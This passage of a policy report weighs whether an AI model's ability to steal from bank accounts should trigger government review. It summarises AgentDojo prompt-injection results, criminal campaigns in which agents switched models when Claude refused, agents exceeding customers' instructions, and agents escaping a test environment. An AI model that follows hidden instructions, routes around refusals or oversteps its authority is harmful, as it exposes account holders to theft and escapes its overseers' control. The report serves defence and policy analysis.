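*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed checks inspect the accounts afterwards to see, for example, whether money moved. The agent therefore can't improve its grade by what it says. AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary instruction, because an agent that can't make the transfer even when its user asks is safe only because it is incompetent.

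In one set of tests across the four settings, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when the hidden message used the correct names for the user and the model. More capable models were often easier to exploit, because weaker ones tended to fail at carrying out the theft. The most effective defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside material, and cut the success rate to 7.5%. For example, if the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions, the agent wouldn't have the payment tool when it read the hidden instruction. This defence is less useful for an agent that pays bills, because that agent needs the payment tool.

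These scores are also out of date, because developers have since changed both the models and the defences. Researchers still use AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026), published in August, tests a new safeguard on it and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks such as shopping. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used AgentDojo's banking tasks to study leaks of personal data instead of theft.

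Unlike the other experiments, AgentDojo measures how easily an attacker can fool an AI agent, and the thief may need no AI at all. A review triggered by the ability to steal would instead assess what a model can do for a criminal. A model could do badly on one test and well on the other, and banks and their customers have reason to care about both dangers.

### When theft pays

A simple formula links success rates to money. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, L the average takings from a success, and c the cost of an attempt. Theft pays when:

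p × L > c

If an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $2,000, the thief breaks even at a success rate of 2.5%, because 0.025 × $2,000 = $50. An agent that fails 39 times out of 40 would therefore cover its costs, though it would sound harmless in a test report. Small tests can't rule out rates this low. Even the 110 failures in Peng and colleagues' study, if independent, are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%.

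The success rate needed to make a profit is even lower when each attempt costs little. GPT-5 found flaws in two of 2,849 contracts, a success rate of 0.07%. The takings averaged $1,847 per flaw, so each run brought in about $1.30 and cost $1.22, for a profit of 8 cents. If the takings had been 6% lower, the scan would have lost money. If model fees fell by two thirds, its profit would be about $2,500. Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall because newer models need fewer tokens to produce an exploit and thieves can learn to skip unpromising contracts.

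Gervais and Zhou add competition to the calculation. They assume that one contract in a thousand can be robbed, that a scan costs $3, and that an attacker and a defender with the same tools each have an even chance of getting there first. The attacker's chance of success per scan is then 0.05%, and the break-even takings are:

$3 ÷ 0.0005 = $6,000

The defender earns a reward of perhaps 10% of the money at risk, so it needs a flaw worth $60,000 to break even. On these assumptions, flaws worth between $6,000 and $60,000 are profitable for a thief to look for but not for a defender. Both figures assume that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one, and they would roughly double if it worked only about half the time, as o3-pro did. The gap between them would remain unless projects paid larger rewards or defensive scans became much cheaper.

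Competition would also have turned GPT-5's small profit into a loss. If the model had faced an even chance of losing each race, its expected revenue would have dropped to about 65 cents per run, roughly half the cost of a run.

The formula leaves out most of what makes stealing from banks difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that banks stop or reverse 70% of the stolen money, and that the people who launder the rest keep 40% of it. The thief's $2,000 shrinks to $600 and then to $360. Somebody also has to supervise the agent and deal with the launderers, which adds $20 of labour to each attempt. Finally, each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an arrest that the thief would pay $500,000 to avoid, which adds another $50. The break-even success rate is now:

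($50 + $20 + $50) ÷ $360 ≈ 33%

The same theft needed only 2.5% before. In the voice-agent study, a success would have needed to bring in only about $12.55 to cover the model's fees, so the cost of using AI is unlikely to be what holds bank thieves back. The chance that a transfer is reversed, the difficulty of laundering the money, the labour involved and the risk of arrest probably matter more. AI could reduce the labour, but it would do less to stop a bank from freezing an account.

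The formula also uses an average, which can mislead when most of the money comes from a few targets. A thief who attacked the SCONE-bench contracts but missed the two richest would have made a small fraction of the expected amount.

### Why a bank account is a different target

Stealing from a smart contract and stealing from a bank both require finding a weakness, getting access, moving the money and keeping it, but the difficulties differ at every step.

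1. A thief has to study the target. Smart contracts often publish their code, and anyone can see how much money they hold. A bank keeps both its software and its customers' balances private, so an outsider may not know whether an account contains $40 or $40,000.

2. The thief then wants to practise. Anyone can copy a blockchain onto a private computer and rehearse a theft until it works. That is also why researchers can measure these thefts so well: the simulation behaves much like the real thing. A thief can't copy a bank. Failed attempts happen on the live system, where they leave records and may lock the account.

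3. Next comes access. A smart contract usually accepts instructions from any user who satisfies its rules, and it doesn't ask who that user is. A bank asks for a password and often a one-time code, and it may notice an unfamiliar device.

4. The money has to move. A flawed contract may pay out its whole balance in seconds, with no employee involved. Banks limit transfers and use software that looks for unusual payments. If an account holds $9,000 and the limit is $2,500 a day, a thief needs four days to empty it, and the customer has three nights in which to notice.

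5. Finally, the thief has to keep it. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible. A bank can sometimes recall a payment or ask the receiving bank to freeze it, although this works best within hours and may fail once somebody has withdrawn the cash.

A high score on SCONE-bench therefore shows ability at the first two steps, against targets where the other three are unusually easy. Multiplying such a score by the average bank balance would not give a reliable forecast of theft.

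Some of the skill probably carries over. Xiao and colleagues argue that an agent that can reason about a contract's code can do the same with other software, and that private code won't stay unexamined for long as agents get better at working out how finished programs function. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of attacks on ordinary software, switching on standard protections cut the agents' success rates substantially, but some attacks still worked. An agent that broke into a bank's payment systems might bypass the customer's login altogether.

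Banks' protections also depend on who appears to be making the payment. If a scammer persuades customers to send the money themselves, they use their own phones and correct passwords, so the bank's software may not flag the payment. The smart-contract studies don't measure how good AI is at this kind of theft. SCONE-bench left out thefts that relied on deceiving people or on stolen private keys (the cryptocurrency equivalent of passwords), and Gervais and Zhou also excluded attacks that needed secret keys. These are the crypto thefts most similar to robbing a bank customer, so a model could score zero on both benchmarks and still be very good at stealing from bank accounts.

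## Bank accounts and AI in 2026: what has happened

AI can help empty a bank account in three ways. Criminals can use it to break into the bank's systems (intrusion) or to trick the customer or bank staff into making a payment (deception). An AI agent can also log in with the customer's password and do more than the customer asked.

The largest reported loss, €95 million from an Italian private bank, came from deception. Intrusions gave criminals data and, according to one report, access to some customers' accounts, but investigators have not published a figure for any money stolen. US banks have found AI agents inside customers' accounts, but the reports did not establish any losses.

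### The campaign against Latin American banks

On 21 October 2026 the security company Straiker published an investigation of CyberCartel, a criminal group that it traces to at least 2012. Straiker found that the group had targeted more than 400 banks, payment companies and other financial firms in Latin America. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that the group used to work mostly by hand and with fixed scripts but had recently handed much of the work to AI agents.

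The agents ran on models from three developers, and SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* describes how they divided the work. Grok agents gathered information about the targets from the web, four agents running on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model directed the operation. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took over when Claude refused. The group also kept its own attack code in reserve, so no single developer could have stopped the operation by making its model refuse. CyberCartel does not appear to have used Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

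Straiker says the agents collected passwords and customer data and entered some bank accounts with very little human help. On 24 September, it examined a copy of the group's database, which held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, as well as passwords, digital keys and notes on more than 200 weaknesses in the targets' systems. Some of the material concerned SPEI, the system Mexican banks use to send each other payments, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026).

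The 903 account numbers average just over two for each of the 400 targets. Either most of the attacks produced very little or the group kept most of what it stole somewhere else.

Straiker did not say how many institutions the group broke into or how much money it took. Business Today explains that the group targeted over 400 institutions, not that it broke into that many, although Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that passwords and details were stolen from over 400. Straiker also withheld the banks' names, so outsiders can't ask them what happened.

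Some outside evidence supports Straiker's account. DonanımHaber reports that The Information saw records of sensitive data stolen from one financial institution. Anthropic investigated and revoked the credential the group used to access Claude. This suggests that the misuse was real, but it doesn't show how much of the attack Claude carried out. Infobae describes the credential as "compromised". If the group stole it from a legitimate customer, identity checks on new customers would not have kept the group out.

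Straiker also has a commercial interest in the story because it sells protection against AI agents. In its *newsroom*, it announced a "kill switch" for agents in August 2026 and, a week later, a partnership with OpenAI, which competes with all three developers involved. This doesn't mean the findings are wrong. There is fairly good evidence that criminals used several AI models to steal financial data, weaker evidence that agents entered accounts almost unaided, and no evidence on whether they emptied any.

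### The South Korean intrusions

Intruders had been stealing data from several South Korean banks since late September. Investigators have better evidence of what the attacker did in this case because the suspect left files on a publicly accessible server in Hong Kong. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found the suspect's conversations with Claude there, according to Clubic's *Il utilisait l'IA pour pirater des banques*.

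The suspect mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. It powered an automated security-testing tool that the suspect used to attack the banks. The suspect used Claude Code, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for other work. Even with these files, CrowdStrike could not determine how much of the intrusions the AI carried out autonomously.

The suspect had asked Claude how criminals resell stolen South Korean data, so the aim was probably to sell information rather than steal deposits. The recent attacks leaked the personal credit information of at least 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, one of the banks affected, according to Tom's Hardware. Criminals can still use such data to empty accounts later, because a caller who knows a customer's loan details is much more convincing when posing as the bank.

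Other security companies have reported similar activity in Latin America. Trend Micro identified two apparently separate groups, one working in Spanish and the other in Portuguese, that used AI agents against governments and financial organizations. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, described a campaign against Brazil's financial sector, but it inferred some of the AI use from a tool's file names, which is weak evidence. CyberCartel is therefore unlikely to be an isolated case, even if Straiker has overstated parts of it.

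### A cloned voice and €95 million

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then the chairman of Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank and Fideuram's owner. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in what sounded like the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini believed it and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

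This account comes from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), and both banks declined to comment. The sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. Another €36 million is still missing after moving through a chain of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. The sources did not account for the remaining €6 million.

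The missing €36 million is about 38% of the total. A fast response saved the rest, even though the head of the bank had ordered the transfers himself. The recovery also required authorities in China, Portugal and Italy to cooperate, which a customer who had lost €3,000 could hardly expect.

Money clearly left a bank in this fraud, but AI's contribution is much less clear. People can forge a WhatsApp message without AI, and nobody can know whether Molesini would have paid without the call, so the but-for test that Koessler and colleagues borrow from law would be hard to apply. The fraudsters also didn't need AI that could hack, because Fideuram's own staff made the payments with valid authority. Cloning a voice doesn't require a frontier model, so a review limited to frontier models could easily miss the tool.

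The case would also probably fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The €95 million was worth about $108 million, roughly a ninth of the statute's $1 billion threshold, and people seem to have directed the scheme throughout.

Fraudsters used the same method in Italy a year earlier, when they copied a minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which the authorities later recovered. Other criminals use AI to write the software for a fraud but carry it out themselves. In June 2026, Elastic Security Labs found a kit for defrauding customers of Mexican banks, and traces in its code indicated that a language model had written most of it.

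US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, up 25% in a year, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The growth could have come from cloned voices, more criminals or more victims coming forward. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026), Laura Spiekerman, who co-founded a company that sells fraud prevention, argues that AI has made fraud so cheap and convincing that banks need to rethink how they store money. Her argument is plausible, but the FTC figures don't show how much of the loss was due to AI.

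### Agents with the customer's password

On 22 October, the day after Straiker's report, Axios reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in their customers' online accounts. In most cases, customers had given an agent their username and password so that it could help with their finances, but the bank had not authorized the access.

Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* that agents had appeared to act without the customer's approval. In one example, an agent telephoned a bank to complain before consulting the account holder. But Mills also said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the Axios report did not establish any financial losses.

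Banks responded by keeping the agents out:

- **JPMorgan Chase** is blocking outside agents that try to log in with customers' passwords. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had told investors on 13 October that letting them in was too risky for clients and for the bank.
- **Morgan Stanley** has begun blocking them too, although a spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.
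- **Citigroup** doesn't let agents log in or make transactions, but customers can share information through approved providers that can read an account without moving money.
- **Charles Schwab** blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, as its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put it in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. It is building a read-only connection for them.

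Schwab's numbers are tiny for a company with millions of customers, but they include only the attempts that Schwab recognized. An agent using a real customer's password in an ordinary web browser can look much like the customer. Banks built their fraud defences to detect strangers pretending to be customers, but in these cases the customer has given the agent access.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the suspension of Fable 5, said in response to the Axios report that most of this activity was "in no way" a cyberattack. He thought banks should support agents that customers had authorized, and that worried banks could limit the agents to read-only access. An agent could then warn a customer about overspending on restaurants, but not pay a bill.

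The banks also have a business reason to keep agents out. They rely on customers' idle deposits as cheap funding, and an agent could move that cash every day to whichever account paid the most interest, as Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* explains. The security concern is still real. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, argues in a post quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* that a fraudster could hide instructions in material the agent reads and make it empty the account. The AgentDojo experiments produced such transfers from mock accounts, but the Axios report did not describe a real theft of this kind.

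The reports therefore support only the conclusion that agents have entered real accounts and that some may have exceeded their instructions. A model could do that without being especially capable, because the customer has already given it the access that a thief would have to steal. Such incidents depend more on the model's propensity to overstep and the permissions it has than on its ability to break into banks.

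### Who bears the loss in the United States

US consumers get most of their protection from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The bank generally has to refund a transfer reported as unauthorized unless it can show that the customer authorized it.

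The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report the theft, and carelessness alone does not increase it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to take $4,000. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning about the stolen password owes at most $50, so the bank refunds at least $3,950. A customer who waits longer can owe up to $500. A customer who says nothing for more than 60 days after the theft appears on a statement can also owe everything the thief takes after those 60 days, if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented it.

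The result depends heavily on who starts the transfer.

| What happened | Who probably bears most of the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief breaks into the bank's systems and moves the money | Bank | The customer authorized nothing |
| A caller tricks the customer into revealing a password, then makes the transfer | Bank | The thief obtained the login by fraud |
| A caller tricks the customer into sending the money | Customer | The customer started the transfer |
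| An agent with the customer's login exceeds its instructions | Customer | The customer supplied the login |
| A fraudster's hidden instruction makes the agent pay | Unclear | The customer trusted the agent, not the fraudster |

Whether a bank reimburses a customer fooled by a cloned voice can therefore depend on who makes the transfer. The bank normally pays if the customer reads out a security code and the caller makes the transfer, but it usually doesn't have to if the customer makes the same transfer on their own phone because the voice told them to.

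Under an exception in Regulation E, a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the customer's permission. If a man gives his niece his card and PIN to withdraw $100 and she takes $1,000, he bears the whole loss.

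If a customer asks an agent to review their spending and it transfers $3,000 instead, the case looks a lot like the niece's. But the exception refers to a "person", which the rule defines as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the person is the company running the agent, or that the agent is the customer's tool, so the customer started the transfer. Either argument would leave the customer without a refund from the bank, though they might still have a claim against the agent's developer.

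The customer has a better argument if a fraudster hijacked the agent, because the customer never gave the fraudster a login and never wanted the payment. The bank would reply that the customer had given account access to the agent that made the transfer. Regulation E was not written with this situation in mind, and its text doesn't settle who is right.

Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are rewriting their customer agreements to clarify liability and restrict automated access, according to Business Today. The agreements can't take away rights that the act gives consumers, so they will have the most effect where the law is unclear. Robinhood, a brokerage, instead offers accounts designed for agents. It separates the agent's money from the customer's other money, limits what the agent can spend and provides a way to shut the agent off. The customer still bears the risk, but someone who put $500 in such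 an account would know that the agent could lose no more than that.

Regulation E does not cover business accounts or most wire transfers. A company's claim depends largely on its contract and on whether the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. If a small firm's AI agent sends the month's payroll to the wrong account, the firm may therefore have less protection than its employees have on their personal accounts.

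### What deposit insurance covers

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank, for each category of account ownership, but it pays only when a bank fails. If a thief takes $40,000 from an account at a healthy bank, the customer has to seek a refund from the bank, not the FDIC.

The government created deposit insurance to stop bank runs. Depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to rush to withdraw it when they hear their bank is in trouble. Insurance works less well if they fear theft, because they could reasonably worry about their savings even at a bank in no danger of failing. It would matter again if enough people withdrew their money to make the bank fail.

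Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked at a Senate hearing after the Axios report about a different kind of bank run, in which AI agents with the power to look for risk suddenly move many customers' money out of banks. The agents would need no hacking ability, and each could be following its instructions.

### What officials asked of banks and developers

An attack on a payment system could do more harm than many separate thefts. If a bank doesn't receive the payments it expects from other banks, it may be unable to make its own, and wages and bills can go unpaid even if nothing was stolen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met bank chiefs to warn them about the cyber risk from models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

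Bank supervisors have mostly directed their requests at banks, over which they have legal powers. The Federal Reserve Board released updated resources on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 2 September. According to a summary by the Dallas Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, banks are expected to match innovation with governance, controls, testing and accountability. The European Central Bank included banks' operational resilience and use of AI in its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. In April 2025, the Bank of England had already named AI-assisted cyberattacks as a possible threat to financial stability, and planned to monitor the risk.

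In December 2025, an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, suggested that AI providers should have "skin in the game", so that they would bear some of the risk. It also proposed changes to the rules for financial firms, but it did not set a capability level at which a model would need review.

Bessent made a similar argument to a House committee in September. He opposed exempting AI laboratories from liability and said making them liable for what they build was the "best way to guarantee safety". His department also helps run the classified cyber review, so the Treasury supports both examining models before release and imposing financial penalties afterwards. But the review is voluntary and concerns hacking, whereas liability could in principle cover a deceptive phone call or an agent that paid the wrong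 person.

The Treasury has not settled how that would work for bank accounts. Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorized transfer. She called the question "incredibly timely" but declined to take a position. She promised to coordinate with bank regulators within the existing legal framework, which suggests she was not proposing new controls on models.

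Liability would also require someone to trace the theft to a particular model. CrowdStrike could name the models in the South Korean case because the suspect had left files exposed. CyberCartel's agents used three developers' models as well as the group's own code, so a bank suing over a stolen deposit might struggle to show which of them had made the theft possible. Fideuram would first have to find out which tool had copied the lawyer's voice.

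## Should a demonstrated ability to steal from accounts trigger review?

No prominent politician, regulator or researcher appears to have proposed government review specifically for models that can steal from bank accounts, though several have made similar, broader arguments. These support a limited theft trigger, which would start a short review but wouldn't block a release by itself.

### The nearest positions

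Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, described the harm most directly in a 22 October post, reproduced by RedState (2026), in which he imagined rogue agents liquidating people's bank accounts and investments. He wrote that the AI company might repay a single victim, but that thefts of hundreds of billions of dollars from millions of accounts would bankrupt it. He thought criminal liability for executives might help beforehand but would be "completely insufficient" once the money was gone. The post doesn't mention testing models, but it implies a need for prevention, and pre-release review is one form of prevention.

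MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

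Gottheimer's reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Theft isn't listed, so it would count only if officials considered it a serious cyber threat.

Financial regulators have mostly worried about attacks on the banking system. In April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said regulators would need to quickly evaluate the threat that Claude Mythos Preview posed to the financial system. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, didn't think a governance framework for such models existed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. He later called for a global initiative to support "safe and responsible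 model release" in a letter to G20 finance ministers, quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*. A theft test would suit that purpose, but neither official is reported to have asked for one.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke in Milan on 16 November about customers' accounts and asked for strict authentication, proof that the customer consented to each action, and technical limits on what agents can do (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). Banks could apply these controls to any agent, regardless of how capable its model was. State attorneys general want Congress to address agentic AI, which federal banking agencies had left out of their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

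Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead favours making developers liable. President Trump argued in September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. These figures match California's SB 53, but the reported causes include no equivalent of that law's theft clause. A model that tricked customers out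 of $2 billion might therefore fall outside the draft.

None of these people was answering a proposal about theft, but their positions imply objections to one.

### What a theft trigger would add

A theft test would provide firmer evidence than training compute, which De Mooy calls "a screen, not a definition of risk". A model that empties accounts at a mock bank has carried out every step of a theft, including those that a hacking test leaves out, such as getting a payment past fraud checks. The result still applies only to the conditions of the test.

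People also understand this harm without much explanation. When Fox News asked Bessent whether Americans should worry about criminals using AI to hack their bank accounts, he replied "You should", according to Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. That familiarity would help officials explain a decision to review a model, because most voters can understand the danger of one that emptied 14 of 20 mock accounts more easily than they can interpret a score on a 32-step cyber range. Familiarity is a poor guide to severity, though, since people may fear a familiar crime more than an unfamiliar catastrophe.

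The argument about smaller losses is stronger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable loss of $900 million would not meet the standard in Anthropic's draft. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics accuse the draft of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The threshold could exclude thefts that cause a great deal of hardship. If criminals used one model to take $1,500 from each of 400,000 households, the total of $600 million would fall below it.

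Such a high figure makes sense when the consequence is a court order against a product that millions of people use. Americans already report losing more than $12 billion a year to fraud, so a low threshold could make almost any popular model eligible for suspension. A review is much less disruptive than a suspension, so it can have a lower threshold. Anthropic seems to accept a similar distinction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the bill would also require testing and regular access for independent evaluators, and these duties would not depend on an imminent billion-dollar loss.

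Simultaneous thefts could also cause a bank run. Suppose a regional bank holds $10 billion in deposits and can pay out $800 million in a day. Thieves take $2,000 from each of 5,000 customers. The bank can easily absorb the $10 million loss, which is 0.1% of deposits. But if the news leads other customers to move 10% of deposits elsewhere that day, the bank has to pay out $1 billion, which is 100 times what the thieves took and $200 million more than it can pay.

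Barr, like Senator Gallego, described a bank run in which many customers' agents move their money at once. He warned that such runs could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to intervene. These runs require no theft, but the same agents could react to news of one.

Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) doubted that such a run would happen soon, because of technical hurdles and because depositors rarely move their money. Banks can also borrow in an emergency. The bank-run argument therefore involves the largest potential harm but has the weakest evidence. It is still a reason for tests to count how many accounts a model can empty at about the same time, as well as how much it takes.

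### Objections about banks, fraud and liability

One objection to a separate threshold for theft is that a general cyber threshold already covers it. A model that can break into a well-defended company can probably break into many banks, and the NSA could add a payment network to its existing tests. Expanding those tests would be cheaper than creating a separate threshold and would cover most intrusions.

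It would do much less about deception. Axios distinguishes between large attacks on financial infrastructure and small, targeted frauds that drain individual accounts, and a cyber test is better suited to the first. The fraud against Fideuram succeeded because its chairman believed a caller. A cyber test could miss a model that is mediocre at finding software flaws but very good at persuading bank customers. A theft trigger is therefore most useful if the mock bank includes people the model can try to deceive.

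A test's result would depend as much on the mock bank's defences as on the model. The same model might empty 15 accounts at one mock bank and none at another. Olson argues in *Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model is a wake-up call* that large banks have some of the world's most secure computer systems and that smaller companies look more vulnerable.

Officials can set the mock bank's defences in advance, as car-safety regulators set the speed of a crash test. They should probably copy the defences of an ordinary small bank, because thieves can choose their targets. Small banks may also be the last to get help. In May, WAMC's *Are bank accounts still safe in this era of rapidly advanced AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given early access to Mythos to JPMorgan and Bank of America, two of about 4,000 US banks. Officials would have to update the mock bank as real defences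 improved, or the test would gradually become a worse measure of a model's ability to steal from real banks.

Another objection is that banks can reverse many thefts or compensate the victims. Toby Walsh, who predicted in a 2017 book that AI would rob banks, said in DT Next's *AI model* that customers needn't be too worried. He cited Australia's deposit insurance and the country's requirement that banks refund fraudulent transactions when the customer isn't at fault. However, deposit insurance doesn't cover theft. Refunds help, but they transfer the loss to the bank and often exclude customers who were tricked into paying.

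This objection is strong for isolated thefts but weaker when thousands of customers need help in the same week. Banks are already planning how to restore customers' access after widespread disruption, according to RedState. A test can account for reversals by counting only money that the mock bank fails to recover.

Unlike any test, liability covers every method of theft, doesn't require officials to predict how criminals will behave, and gives developers a continuing reason to improve their safeguards.

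DeSantis replies that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $30 billion available for compensation. It could repay one million customers who lost $5,000 each, a total of $5 billion. If 40 million customers lost the same amount, the total would be $200 billion, and each would receive only $750. Liability also requires someone to trace the theft to the developer's model, which was difficult in several of the 2026 cases.

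Tests and liability could support each other. A developer whose model had emptied mock accounts would struggle to claim in court that a similar theft was unforeseeable. Developers might therefore avoid the test, so the government would have to require it or run it itself.

### Objections about which models a test would reach

One objection to a theft trigger is that simple fraud doesn't need a frontier model. Criminals can clone a voice or write a convincing message with older and smaller tools, which would stay on the market even if the newest models were reviewed. This objection is largely correct, so officials shouldn't present a theft trigger as an answer to everyday scams. Other measures suit that purpose better. FedScoop describes one, the SCAM Act, a bill from Senators Bernie Moreno and Ruben Gallego to crack down on fraudulent social media advertisements. A theft trigger would be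 useful only where a new model could do something older ones could not, so reviewers should test older models too.

Open-weight models are a harder problem for government review. The suspect in the South Korean intrusions mainly used one, and no US review could have taken it out of circulation. In August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include such models in its voluntary tests. Even if it does, foreign developers can decline to take part.

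But reviewing closed models would still help, because it would give banks early warning. AISI found that open models lag closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. If the lag were the same for theft and a closed model robbed the mock bank in January, banks could expect a downloadable model with the same ability between May and August. Until then, they could strengthen the defences that the closed model had beaten.

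Finally, a demonstration may come too late. By the time a finished model fails a test, the developer's staff may have used it for months, intruders may have copied the weights, and agents may have escaped a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. A threshold that requires proof of serious harm would delay review even further. The remedy is to set the threshold below the level of ability that would cause such harm, and to test models during development as well as before release. Some reviews would then find no reason for concern, which seems acceptable if they are short and have a fixed end date.

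### A threshold in six parts

A theft threshold could require review when a model meets every condition in the following table. The numbers are illustrative but logically related. The mock bank has 100 accounts averaging $3,000 each.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Testers give the model one general instruction and no help after that |
| Realism | The model starts outside the bank with no valid staff or customer logins, and can contact simulated customers and staff |
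| Defences | Passwords, one-time codes, transfer limits, fraud checks and staff who can freeze payments are all active |
| Success rate | At least one of 20 runs succeeds, and a person confirms it from the records |
| Cost and number of accounts | A successful run empties at least 10 accounts, and model fees average no more than $1,000 per run |
| Safeguards | Off when testers measure capability; on in a second test that informs the decision about release |

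An account counts as emptied only if the money is still missing after three days on the mock bank's clock. This gives the bank a realistic chance to freeze or recall payments.

The success rate, the cost and the number of accounts work together. Under the most lenient combination, a thief would pay for 20 runs and succeed once:

Cost: 20 × $1,000 = $20,000

Takings: 10 × $3,000 = $30,000

A thief who kept two thirds of the takings would break even. One who kept 40% after paying money launderers would have $12,000 left and lose $8,000. The threshold would therefore catch some models shortly before theft became profitable, but it is better to err early when the only consequence is a review.

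The autonomy rule makes it clear that the model, not a skilled tester, carried out the theft. But it can also understate the risk, because real criminals can help a model when it gets stuck. Reviewers could repeat failed runs with limited human help and report those results separately.

The hardest part is making the simulation realistic. Using other AI models as the customers keeps it cheap, but they may be easier or harder to fool than people. Testers could use them for the 20 runs and then check the results with a smaller group of volunteers, who wouldn't know which calls were fake and would have only fictitious money to lose.

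### Who could run the test

Testers can lawfully check whether a model can steal from accounts if they own the simulated bank or have its owner's permission, use invented accounts and get informed consent from any volunteers. They shouldn't use a live bank because, even if it agreed, payments would pass through other institutions whose owners and customers had not. The test network would also need strict isolation from the internet, given what happened in other cyber tests in the summer.

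Banks would have to supply much of the knowledge for the simulation. The US Treasury encouraged major banks to try Mythos on their own systems before any public release, according to MyJoyOnline's *Finance ministers and top bankers raise serious concerns about Mythos AI model*. They could contribute realistic fraud checks and examples of how staff respond to suspicious payments. Many small banks rent their main software from outside suppliers, so a supplier would probably have to license a copy. Including that software would also make the simulation more useful. In his letter, quoted by The Western Journal, Bailey singled out "highly concentrated third-party service providers" as a danger because a flaw at one could expose many banks at once.

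Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The federally funded research centres that Liu recommends would partly address this, because the ones she names already have secure facilities and technical staff. One of them could build and run the mock bank, the Treasury or a banking regulator could set its defences, and a separate agency could decide how to respond to the result. The UK's AISI also has the experience to run a similar test, though it would need help from banks.

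The agency should publish the six conditions and keep the mock bank's specific weaknesses secret, for the same reasons that apply to the government's cyber threshold.

### Three invented results

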